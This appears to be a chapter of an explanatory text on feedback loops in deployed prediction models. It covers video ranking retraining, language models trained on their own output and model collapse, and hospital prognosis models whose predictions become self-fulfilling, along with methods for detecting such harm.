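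## Video ranking and language models: slow change can look like consistency

Pooled retraining kept a school's successive models close together even though no stable model existed. On a video platform, successive models can look just as consistent when a stable model does exist but is still far away. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Moritz Hardt considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The platform promotes videos with high predictions, and people then watch them for longer. If $f_t(x)$ is the deployed prediction for video $x$, its average watch time is

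$$\alpha f^*(x) + \beta f_t(x)$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback and $\alpha$ is the weight of $f^*$. Hardt calls $f^*$ the stable signal, meaning the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, which might be the video's quality.

As in the coin example, retraining sets each prediction to the average outcome:

$$f_{t+1} = \alpha f^* + \beta f_t$$

The stable model, which this rule leaves unchanged, is

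$$f_{PS} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\,f^*$$

Each retraining multiplies the difference from this model by $\beta$, so retraining converges if $\beta$ is between $-1$ and 1. Promotion also changes how often people see each video, but this doesn't affect the best prediction for any single video as long as the platform sometimes shows every kind of video.

### Consistent long before it is right

Suppose the platform only needs a ranking, so it measures scores relative to their average and rescales each new model to length 1 before deploying it. Let $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, and let the first model $z_0$ be at a right angle to quality, so its scores are uncorrelated with how good the videos are.

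Retraining returns $0.1f^* + 0.9z_0$, which has length $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.81} = 0.906$. The new model's cosine with the old one is $0.9/0.906 = 0.994$, and its cosine with quality is $0.1/0.906 = 0.11$. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Retraining | Cosine with previous model | Cosine with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.9997 | 0.97 |

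The consistency score barely changes while the ranking goes from nearly useless to very good. The score is high in the first round because the model turns only 6 of the 90 degrees between its starting direction and quality. A weaker signal makes the score more misleading. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.99$, the first retraining has a cosine of 0.99995 with the old model and 0.01 with quality. With no feedback, the first retraining would reach quality and score 0 for consistency.

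The initial model also looks accurate when deployed. In the main example, its avoidable squared error averages 0.02, while the predictable part of watch time has an average square of 0.82, so the model explains about 98% of the predictable variation. The percentage is this high because the model's own promotions cause most of that variation.

Rodemann, Fischer and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem in a 2026 preprint listed by MCML, a machine learning research centre in Munich. They find that the more a model changes the world its data come from, the less it can learn from those data.

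### When feedback is stronger than the signal

If $\beta$ is above 1, plain retraining doesn't converge. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$, without rescaling, and the first model is again at a right angle to quality. The error in the first model doubles every round. The part that comes from quality soon grows at the same rate but stays smaller, so the model's direction settles about 84 degrees away from quality. As in the earlier forecasting example, cosine consistency hides the problem because it approaches 1 while the model gap doubles every round.

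Hardt proposes two remedies. One is regularization, here a penalty of $\delta f(x)^2$ on large predictions, which changes the rule to

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

The contraction factor becomes $\beta/(1+\delta)$, so a large enough penalty makes retraining converge however strong the positive feedback is. With $\beta = 2$ and $\delta = 4$, the factor is 0.4 and the model settles at $0.033f^*$. It ranks videos by quality, but actual watch time is $0.167f^*$, five times the prediction.

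The other remedy is normalization, the rescaling to length 1 used in the table. It stops the inherited error from growing, so the contribution from quality can accumulate. If $\varphi_t$ is the angle between the deployed model and quality, Hardt proves that

$$\tan\frac{\varphi_t}{2} \le \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^t \tan\frac{\varphi_0}{2}$$

This holds for any positive $\alpha$ and any $\beta \ge 0$, unless the first model is the exact opposite of quality. Convergence can still be slow. A model that starts at a right angle to quality takes 30 rounds to get within 5 degrees of it with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and about 310 rounds with weights of 0.01 and 0.99. Farina and Perdomo note that a large social media platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At 36 deployments a year, 30 rounds take ten months and 310 take almost nine years, by which time most of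 the videos would be different.

Both remedies recover the direction of the stable signal but not its size. Direction is enough for ranking, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged, but it isn't enough for probabilities. Hardt shows that the same retraining rule can apply to log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression makes its predictions. If a bank's penalty halved every log-odds, a borrower with a 4.7% risk of default would appear to have an 18.2% risk.

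Even the ranking can be wrong if feedback differs between videos. Suppose video A gets 0.10 from its quality and has $\beta = 0.5$, while video B gets 0.08 and has $\beta = 0.8$, perhaps because it appeals to people who watch whatever the platform suggests. Their stable predictions are $0.10/0.5 = 0.2$ and $0.08/0.2 = 0.4$, so B ranks higher despite its lower quality. In this example, a penalty above $\delta = 1$ restores the right order because it makes the difference in feedback matter less.

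Normalization has a similar limit. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and promotion multiplies the part of a score that reflects quality by 0.9, but the part that reflects clickbait by 1.2. With normalized retraining, successive models become identical, but their cosine is 0.33 with quality and 0.94 with clickbait. Hardt's theorem for uneven feedback doesn't cover this case, because it requires the feedback on everything unrelated to the signal to be weaker than the signal plus the feedback on the signal.

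The stable signal also need not be quality. It is whatever makes people watch regardless of the ranking, which could include a misleading thumbnail.

### Estimating feedback from three models

One consistency score can't distinguish a slow loop from a settled one, but two consecutive changes can. Subtracting the retraining rule for one round from the rule for the next gives

$$f_{t+2} - f_{t+1} = \frac{\beta}{1+\delta}\,(f_{t+1} - f_t)$$

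Three consecutive models therefore reveal $\beta$:

$$\beta = (1+\delta)\,\frac{(f_{t+2}-f_{t+1})\cdot(f_{t+1}-f_t)}{\|f_{t+1}-f_t\|^2}$$

Dividing one model gap by the previous one would give only the size of $\beta/(1+\delta)$. This formula also gives the sign, which is negative if each change partly reverses the last, as might happen with a traffic forecast.

Suppose the platform uses no penalty, and three consecutive models predict 4, 4.6 and 5.14 minutes for a video. The changes are 0.6 and 0.54, so $\beta = 0.54/0.6 = 0.9$. The contribution from quality is $4.6 - 0.9 \times 4 = 1$ minute, and the stable prediction is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ minutes. For another video, the models predict 8, 7.4 and 6.86 minutes, and the same calculation gives a stable prediction of 2 minutes. The third model still ranks the second video higher, but the platform already has enough information to reverse the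 order. As Hardt points out, it could stop retraining and switch directly to the stable model.

That jump would be a mistake if $\beta$ were above 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$, the formula for the stable model gives $-0.1f^*$, which ranks the best videos last. People would rarely watch good videos because the platform ranked them low, so the low predictions would come true. The model would be stable and predict average watch time perfectly, but its ranking would be the worst possible. The platform should rank by the recovered signal $\alpha f^*$ instead.

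### Drift and noise

The estimate assumes that average watch time responds linearly to the latest prediction, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in every round. It also assumes that retraining uses unlimited data and finds the best prediction for every video. Hardt also allows $\beta$ to vary between videos, in which case the platform has to estimate it separately for each one.

Drift can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the first video becomes more popular for outside reasons between the two retrainings, so that its contribution from quality rises from 1 minute to 1.2. The third prediction is then 5.34 instead of 5.14. The changes between predictions are 0.6 and 0.74, which implies that $\beta$ is 1.23. The formula would give a stable prediction of 1.4 minutes, when the correct value is now 12. Such errors are likely in practice because, as Lee and Zrnic observe, the model is rarely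 the only cause of a shift in the data.

Sampling noise biases the estimate downwards, because a random error that raises the middle model makes the first change larger and the second smaller. If noise accounts for half of the first squared gap, the estimate falls from 0.9 to about 0.4. Once the loop has settled and only noise moves the model, the estimate averages about $-0.05$, regardless of how many videos the platform uses. The estimate is therefore most reliable early on, when the models are still changing a lot.

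Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, offer a better method for a system that drifts. They warn that today's and tomorrow's predictions are almost always strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other, so they add a small random number to each deployed prediction and measure how much the next prediction changes in response. Nothing else in the system depends on these random numbers, so any relationship between them and later predictions must come from feedback.

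The precision of the estimate of $\beta$ depends on the size of the added noise relative to the natural variation. If the noise is a fifth as large as the variation that the current prediction doesn't explain, 10,000 videos give a standard error of 0.05. In a pilot, Wager and colleagues added simulated feedback to logs from a search engine's classifier, and their method recovered the feedback's approximate shape, including a jump. A video platform could apply the idea directly to watch time, without waiting for the next model. But promoting one video takes viewers from others, so the platform would have to account for effects between videos.

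### Language models that learn from their own text

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word. If people publish its output online, some of that output can end up in the training data for its successor. Hardt applies the same reasoning to this loop. Let $P^*$ be the probabilities in human text, $P_t$ those of the current model, and $\lambda$ the share of the next training set that the current model wrote. With unlimited data, training reproduces the mixture exactly:

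$$P_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)P^* + \lambda P_t$$

The error therefore shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ each round. With 10% human text, 12% of the initial error remains after 20 rounds. With no human text, $\lambda = 1$ and the model never changes, so it is perfectly consistent but keeps all of its initial error.

The error can still go to zero while the share of human text declines, but only if the decline is slow enough. It goes to zero if the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but never falls below half its initial value if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Successive models become more alike in both cases, so consistency between them doesn't show whether the error is going to zero.

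Keeping all the old data also slows correction. Suppose a developer adds the same amount of text each round, 10% of it written by humans, and trains on everything collected so far. Hardt's formula implies that halving the error eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. If the developer trained only on the newest mixture, halving the error would take seven more rounds.

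### Model collapse

Because real training sets are finite, a model trained only on its own output changes. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a fair die that is rolled ten times and then reweighted to match the results. If no 2s come up, the die can never land on 2 again. There is a 73% chance that at least one face will disappear in the first round. On average, the chance that two rolls differ falls by a tenth each round, until only one face remains. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that a loop with no real data converges to a single outcome. Every later version of the model is then identical, and so perfectly consistent with the one before it.

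In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on its own text for ten generations. The table shows its perplexity on a standard test text (lower is better) and its entropy, which measures how varied its predictions are.

| Generation | Perplexity, no real data | Entropy, no real data | Perplexity, 10% real data | Entropy, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
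| 0 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 2.64 | 32.9 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 50.1 | 1.25 | 33.8 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 208.0 | 0.78 | 29.7 | 2.21 |

Without real data, the model appeared to improve for two generations while its predictions became less varied. In separate runs on children's stories, successive models' internal representations also became more alike before perplexity rose sharply. Zhang proposes using such changes as an early warning, which in those runs came a median of two generations before the visible collapse.

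The GPT-2 results make that warning look less reliable. Zhang's main threshold is half the starting entropy. Without real data, GPT-2 fell below it in generation 4, after perplexity had more than doubled from its lowest point. With 10% real data, GPT-2 fell below it in generation 2 and then recovered. The story experiment also sampled text at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely words. This would narrow a model's output even with unlimited data, so sampling error isn't the only cause of the decline.

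Other results disagree about how much real data is enough. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) reanalyses the 2024 experiments by Shumailov and colleagues that made model collapse widely known. The abrupt change in perplexity was 3.8 times as large with no real data as with 10%. But *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. This is compatible with Hardt's result, in which the synthetic text improves along with the model that writes it. If 0.1% of every training set came from the same flawed source, 0.1% of that source's error would remain however much data the developer added.

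Some of the fastest reported collapses may be due to the software. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, repeatedly trained eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own text. They generated it with vLLM, a common program for running language models, which uses a number called a seed to set its random draws. When a researcher gives one seed to a whole batch, every prompt gets the same sequence of draws, and reusing the seed repeats that sequence in the next generation. For one of the models, StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations depended heavily on this choice:

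| Same draws for every prompt | Same draws every generation | Unique four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Yes | No | 96% |
| No | Yes | 99.8% |
| No | No | 99.9% |

The repeated draws favour the same words at the same positions each time. Training makes those words more likely, and the next generation's draws favour them again, so the random numbers act as a stable signal that the model learns. After three generations, the model itself produced some of the repetition. When Liu and Han gave each prompt its own seed, 46% of the texts still contained a phrase that had appeared in every text under the shared seed.

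With separate seeds, five of the eight models changed slowly, while the other three became incoherent within three generations. The incoherent text still scored well for diversity because it had little repetition. Most settings had only one run, so the exact figures could vary, but seven models lost diversity quickly with the repeated seed and kept it with separate ones. Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in a published study of model collapse. In one round of that study's data, three quarters of the texts appeared 54 to 60 times each.

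All these calculations require the developer to know how much of the training data is human, which is difficult for text from the web. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, list data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering as common precautions, and identify theoretical cases in which these precautions fail. Even in Hardt's idealized loop, a developer who believed that half of the data was human would expect one round of training to halve the model's error, but if the true share were 10%, halving it would take seven rounds.

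## Hospital prognosis: accurate, consistent and harmful

A settled model can still do harm. A video ranking may promote the wrong videos, and a hospital model can lead to deaths, because doctors sometimes use predicted survival to decide who gets treatment. If a model predicts that a group of patients will do badly, doctors may withhold treatment, the patients then do badly, and the prediction looks right. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) work out when this happens and why routine checks can miss it.

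### Treating the wrong patients

The central example is hypothetical but based on realistic medical assumptions. A medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise the centre to use it less.

1. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner.
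2. The centre keeps radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival, assuming that the side effects are worthwhile for them. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get it.
3. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping, and more of them die within six months.
4. The centre tests the model on the new records and finds that it separates survivors from non-survivors even better than before.

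In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. Without it, 60% of the slow group still survive, but only 20% of the fast group do. The model learned from treated patients, so it predicts survival rates of 60% and 40%. The centre treats only patients with a prediction above 50%, so the fast group goes untreated and the number of survivors falls from 500 to 400.

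### What the usual checks find

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher predictions to patients who go on to have the outcome than to those who don't. The usual measure is the AUC. If someone picks one survivor and one non-survivor at random, the AUC is the chance that the model gave the survivor the higher prediction, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5. For a model with only two possible predictions, the appendix to van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint gives a simple formula:

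$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity})$$

Here sensitivity is the share of survivors who had the higher prediction, and specificity is the share of non-survivors who had the lower one. In the old records, both are 300 out of 500, so the AUC is 0.60. After deployment, 300 of the 400 survivors had the higher prediction and 400 of the 600 non-survivors had the lower one, so the AUC rises to 0.71. If a prediction above 50% counts as "will survive", accuracy rises from 60% to 70%.

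The theorem behind the example covers a model with one yes-or-no feature. It assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that they now treat only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC rises exactly when the difference in outcomes between the groups widens. That can happen because the group with the worse prognosis got worse or because the other group got better. To know which, one has to know whom doctors treated before:

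| Treated before | Model now selects | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients likely to do well | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one | Patients likely to do well | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

These conditions don't include the model's accuracy on the old records. An accurate model and a poor one can be equally harmful if they lead to the same treatment decisions. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful deployments that raised the AUC by more than 0.1. They offer the table for judging past deployments, not for approving new ones.

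Calibration is the other standard check. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of patients with a predicted survival of 40% do survive. In the radiotherapy example, only 20% of these patients survive after deployment, so the check would flag the model. But it would also flag a model whose predictions helped patients avoid a bad outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that predict hospital readmission, where a high-risk prediction can lead to follow-up care that prevents the readmission, making the model appear to overestimate risk.

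Staying calibrated isn't a sign of benefit either. The paper's second theorem shows that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either each group's treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to survival. In that sense the model is useless for decisions. This result also depends on each prediction belonging to a single group. Suppose two equally large groups both have a predicted survival of 40%, and both lose treatment. If survival falls to 30% in one and rises to 50% in the other, the model stays calibrated even though it harmed one group and helped the other.

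### Retraining makes the harm permanent

The paper studies one deployment and no retraining, so what follows is inferred from its example. If the centre sees that the model overestimated survival for fast-growing tumours and retrains it on the new records, the new version predicts 60% and 20%. The cutoff is still 50%, so the same patients go untreated, the same share of them survive, and every later retraining produces the same model.

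| Stage | Predicted survival, slow / fast | Actual survival, slow / fast | Survivors per 1,000 | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, old records | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% | 500 | 60% | 0.60 |
| First model, deployed | 60% / 40% | 60% / 20% | 400 | 70% | 0.71 |
| Retrained model, deployed | 60% / 20% | 60% / 20% | 400 | 70% | 0.71 |

Churn in treatment decisions is zero throughout. If the model is a logistic regression with a constant and one weight for fast growth, the cosine between the first two versions is 0.97. After that, the cosine between successive versions is 1 and the model gap is zero. The retrained model is also calibrated, both on its training data and after deployment. As the second theorem implies, launching it changed nothing, so it left in place a policy under which 100 fewer patients in every 1,000 survive.

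In the radiotherapy example, going without treatment lowers a patient group's next prediction and keeps it below the cutoff, whereas in the school example successful help raised the next prediction. The hospital's records also no longer include any treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so more data of the same kind would never show that the treatment works.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence for ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its example, a model predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Doctors offer ECMO only above 10%, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. The model is retrained on such cases and then predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improved over the years, the hospital would not notice any benefit for these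 patients because none of them would receive it.

### The effect of deploying and the effect of retraining

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, define two quantities that a hospital could easily confuse. Let $\bar Y(\theta)$ be the average outcome when doctors use model $\theta$, and $\bar Y(\text{none})$ the average when they use no model. The deployment effect is

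$$\tau(\theta) = \bar Y(\theta) - \bar Y(\text{none})$$

and the retraining effect of replacing $\theta$ with $\theta'$ is

$$\rho(\theta', \theta) = \bar Y(\theta') - \bar Y(\theta)$$

In the radiotherapy example, both versions have a deployment effect of −10 percentage points on survival, and the retraining effect is zero. Replacing a model with an identical one always has a retraining effect of zero, whether the model increases or reduces survival. Consistency between versions therefore gives no information about the deployment effect.

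Their own example has the reverse problem. A model raises an alarm for people at high risk, and the alarm leads to action that always prevents the bad outcome. Deployment cuts the rate of bad outcomes from about 50% to 3%, an effect of −0.47. A retrained model then learns from records in which the people at highest risk did well, so it stops raising alarms. The retraining effect is +0.47, which cancels the whole benefit. (The printed risk formula would give effects of 0.28, so the simulation must have used a steeper curve.)

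A loop can also settle between these extremes. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment, where doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk. A stable model might predict 30%, which leads to partial treatment and a true risk of 30%. The prediction is correct, but the patient's risk is three times what it would be with full treatment.

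To measure the deployment effect directly, a hospital needs outcomes from patients whose doctors used the model and from comparable patients whose doctors didn't. To measure the retraining effect, it needs outcomes under both the old and new versions of the model. Boeken and colleagues prove that patients' features and outcomes from only one of these settings are not enough without further assumptions.

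They also propose a method that needs outcomes from just one setting, as long as the hospital records doctors' treatment decisions in both. Before launch, it would work like this:

1. From existing records, estimate survival for each kind of patient under each treatment.
2. Show one doctor the model's prediction and record which treatment that doctor would choose. A second doctor, who hasn't seen the prediction, decides the actual treatment.
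3. Average the estimated survival over the first doctor's choices, and compare it with actual survival.

Once the model is in use, doctors can instead state their intended treatment before they see the prediction. The same method can compare two versions of a model. It requires the hospital to record everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and to have past examples of every treatment that doctors might choose for each kind of patient. The radiotherapy centre treated everyone before deployment, so it has no records of what happens to fast-growing tumours without radiotherapy. Boeken and colleagues' example has the same gap, because nobody receives the preventive action before deployment.

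### Comparing with patients who go without the model

The most direct check is to pick patients at random and not show their doctors the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose such a holdout group mainly to supply training data from patients whose treatment the predictions haven't influenced. Retraining on that data would fix the alarm model but wouldn't help the radiotherapy patients. The retrained model would again predict 60% and 40%, and the cutoff would again exclude everyone with a fast-growing tumour. The centre would find the harm only by comparing survival, which would be 50% in the holdout group and 40% among the other patients.

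How many patients this takes depends on the size of the harm. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study a test that assigns predictions at random and compares the outcomes. In a hospital, that could mean telling doctors at random that a patient will die, but the arithmetic also applies to randomizing access to a model. If $a$ and $b$ are the outcome rates in the two groups, their formula for the number of patients per group is

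$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2(a+b) - (a+b)^2}{2(a-b)^2}$$

For survival rates of 50% and 40%, this gives 190 patients per group. A test of that size would still miss the harm about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 385 patients per group. If the centre compares only patients with fast-growing tumours, whose survival is 40% in one group and 20% in the other, about 80 per group are enough for the same chance of detection. Detecting a fall in overall survival from 50% to 48% with that chance would require about 9,800 per group.

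In a trial that randomizes individual patients, doctors who see some patients' scores may learn the pattern and apply it to everyone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster-randomized trial, in which some caregivers get the model and others don't. Such a trial usually needs more patients, because patients of the same caregiver tend to have similar outcomes. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the model, but in random order, so during the rollout some sites are still without it. Researchers in Wales used this design to study a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions. Comparing survival before and after a launch is less reliable, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

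The comparison also has to include sites with no model. A trial of the old radiotherapy model against the retrained one would find no difference, because the same patients are denied treatment under both. The trial also has to measure outcomes that matter to patients, including survival and the side effects the centre wanted to spare them.

Where randomization isn't feasible, a hospital can compare patients just above and just below the treatment cutoff, as the Wisconsin researchers did with students. The standard method assumes a fixed model and cutoff. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) extends it to systems that keep changing. The extended method calculates the score each patient would have received under other versions of the system, then compares patients whose full sets of scores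 are similar. In one simulation, the cutoff for referring patients to preventive care rose from 10% to about 18% as the program adjusted to its capacity. The method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true effect of 24.7.

This method works only if treatment strictly follows the cutoff, and it estimates the effect only for patients close to it. The ECMO patient whose predicted survival was 9% would have been close to the 10% cutoff. After retraining, similar patients score 0%, and no treated patients have similar scores to compare them with. The best time to use the method is therefore soon after the first launch.

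### Is it wrong to withhold a model?

If a score helps doctors, patients in a holdout group miss that benefit, usually without having consented. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) takes this objection seriously. Asking for consent only partly answers it, because volunteers differ from other patients and a model trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Randomizing whole hospitals or regions gives neighbours the same care, but makes care depend on where people live.

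They conclude that the answer depends on the model. They find a holdout group easier to defend for SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts emergency admissions over the next year, because the risk isn't immediate and the score is a small part of what a family doctor considers. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its predictions every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital, and a missed warning could be fatal, so they consider a holdout group for it a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

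Even when a score helps patients, withholding it from a holdout group can do relatively little harm. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate the best holdout size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they suggest holding out 10,271 women, or 2.6%. Their figures, partly based on synthetic data, imply about 17 to 32 extra cases among those women, while the score would prevent roughly 630 to 1,230 cases among the rest.

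All these arguments depend on the score being beneficial, which a hospital doesn't know at first. In the radiotherapy example, patients are better off without the model. Chislett and colleagues accept that there may be real uncertainty about a model's benefit when it is first deployed, and that is when a randomized rollout is easiest to justify. A stepped rollout could suit even a sepsis model, since hospitals that haven't installed it yet aren't taking anything away from their patients. Once a trial has shown a clear benefit, withholding the model becomes much harder to justify.

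Balcarcel and colleagues point out that trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. This delay justifies quicker designs for later updates, but not skipping the first comparison, because a harmful first version can corrupt the records that every later version learns from.

### What hospitals monitor now

Many deployed models get little monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review, found that models in clinical use often lacked a strategy for updating. It recommends a well-designed impact study and a plan for when and how to update.

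More monitoring of predictive performance alone would not be enough. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, predictive performance is the main focus of the FDA's guiding principles and the only focus of the European Medicines Agency's recommendations on monitoring. Balcarcel and colleagues add that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require researchers to report how predictions and the resulting treatments might affect later performance. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (2025) goes further and recommends checking cancer models for clinical impact as well as statistical performance.

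Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. also recommend models that predict each patient's outcome under each available treatment. Such models need data from large randomized trials, or observational records that capture everything relevant to the treatment decision. With the right data, the radiotherapy centre would learn that treatment raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours but does not change it for slow-growing ones. It could then halve its use of radiotherapy by treating only the fast group, and still keep all 500 survivors. Under this policy, the same survival predictions as before would have an accuracy of 60% and an AUC of 0.60, both lower than under the policy that led to 100 more deaths.
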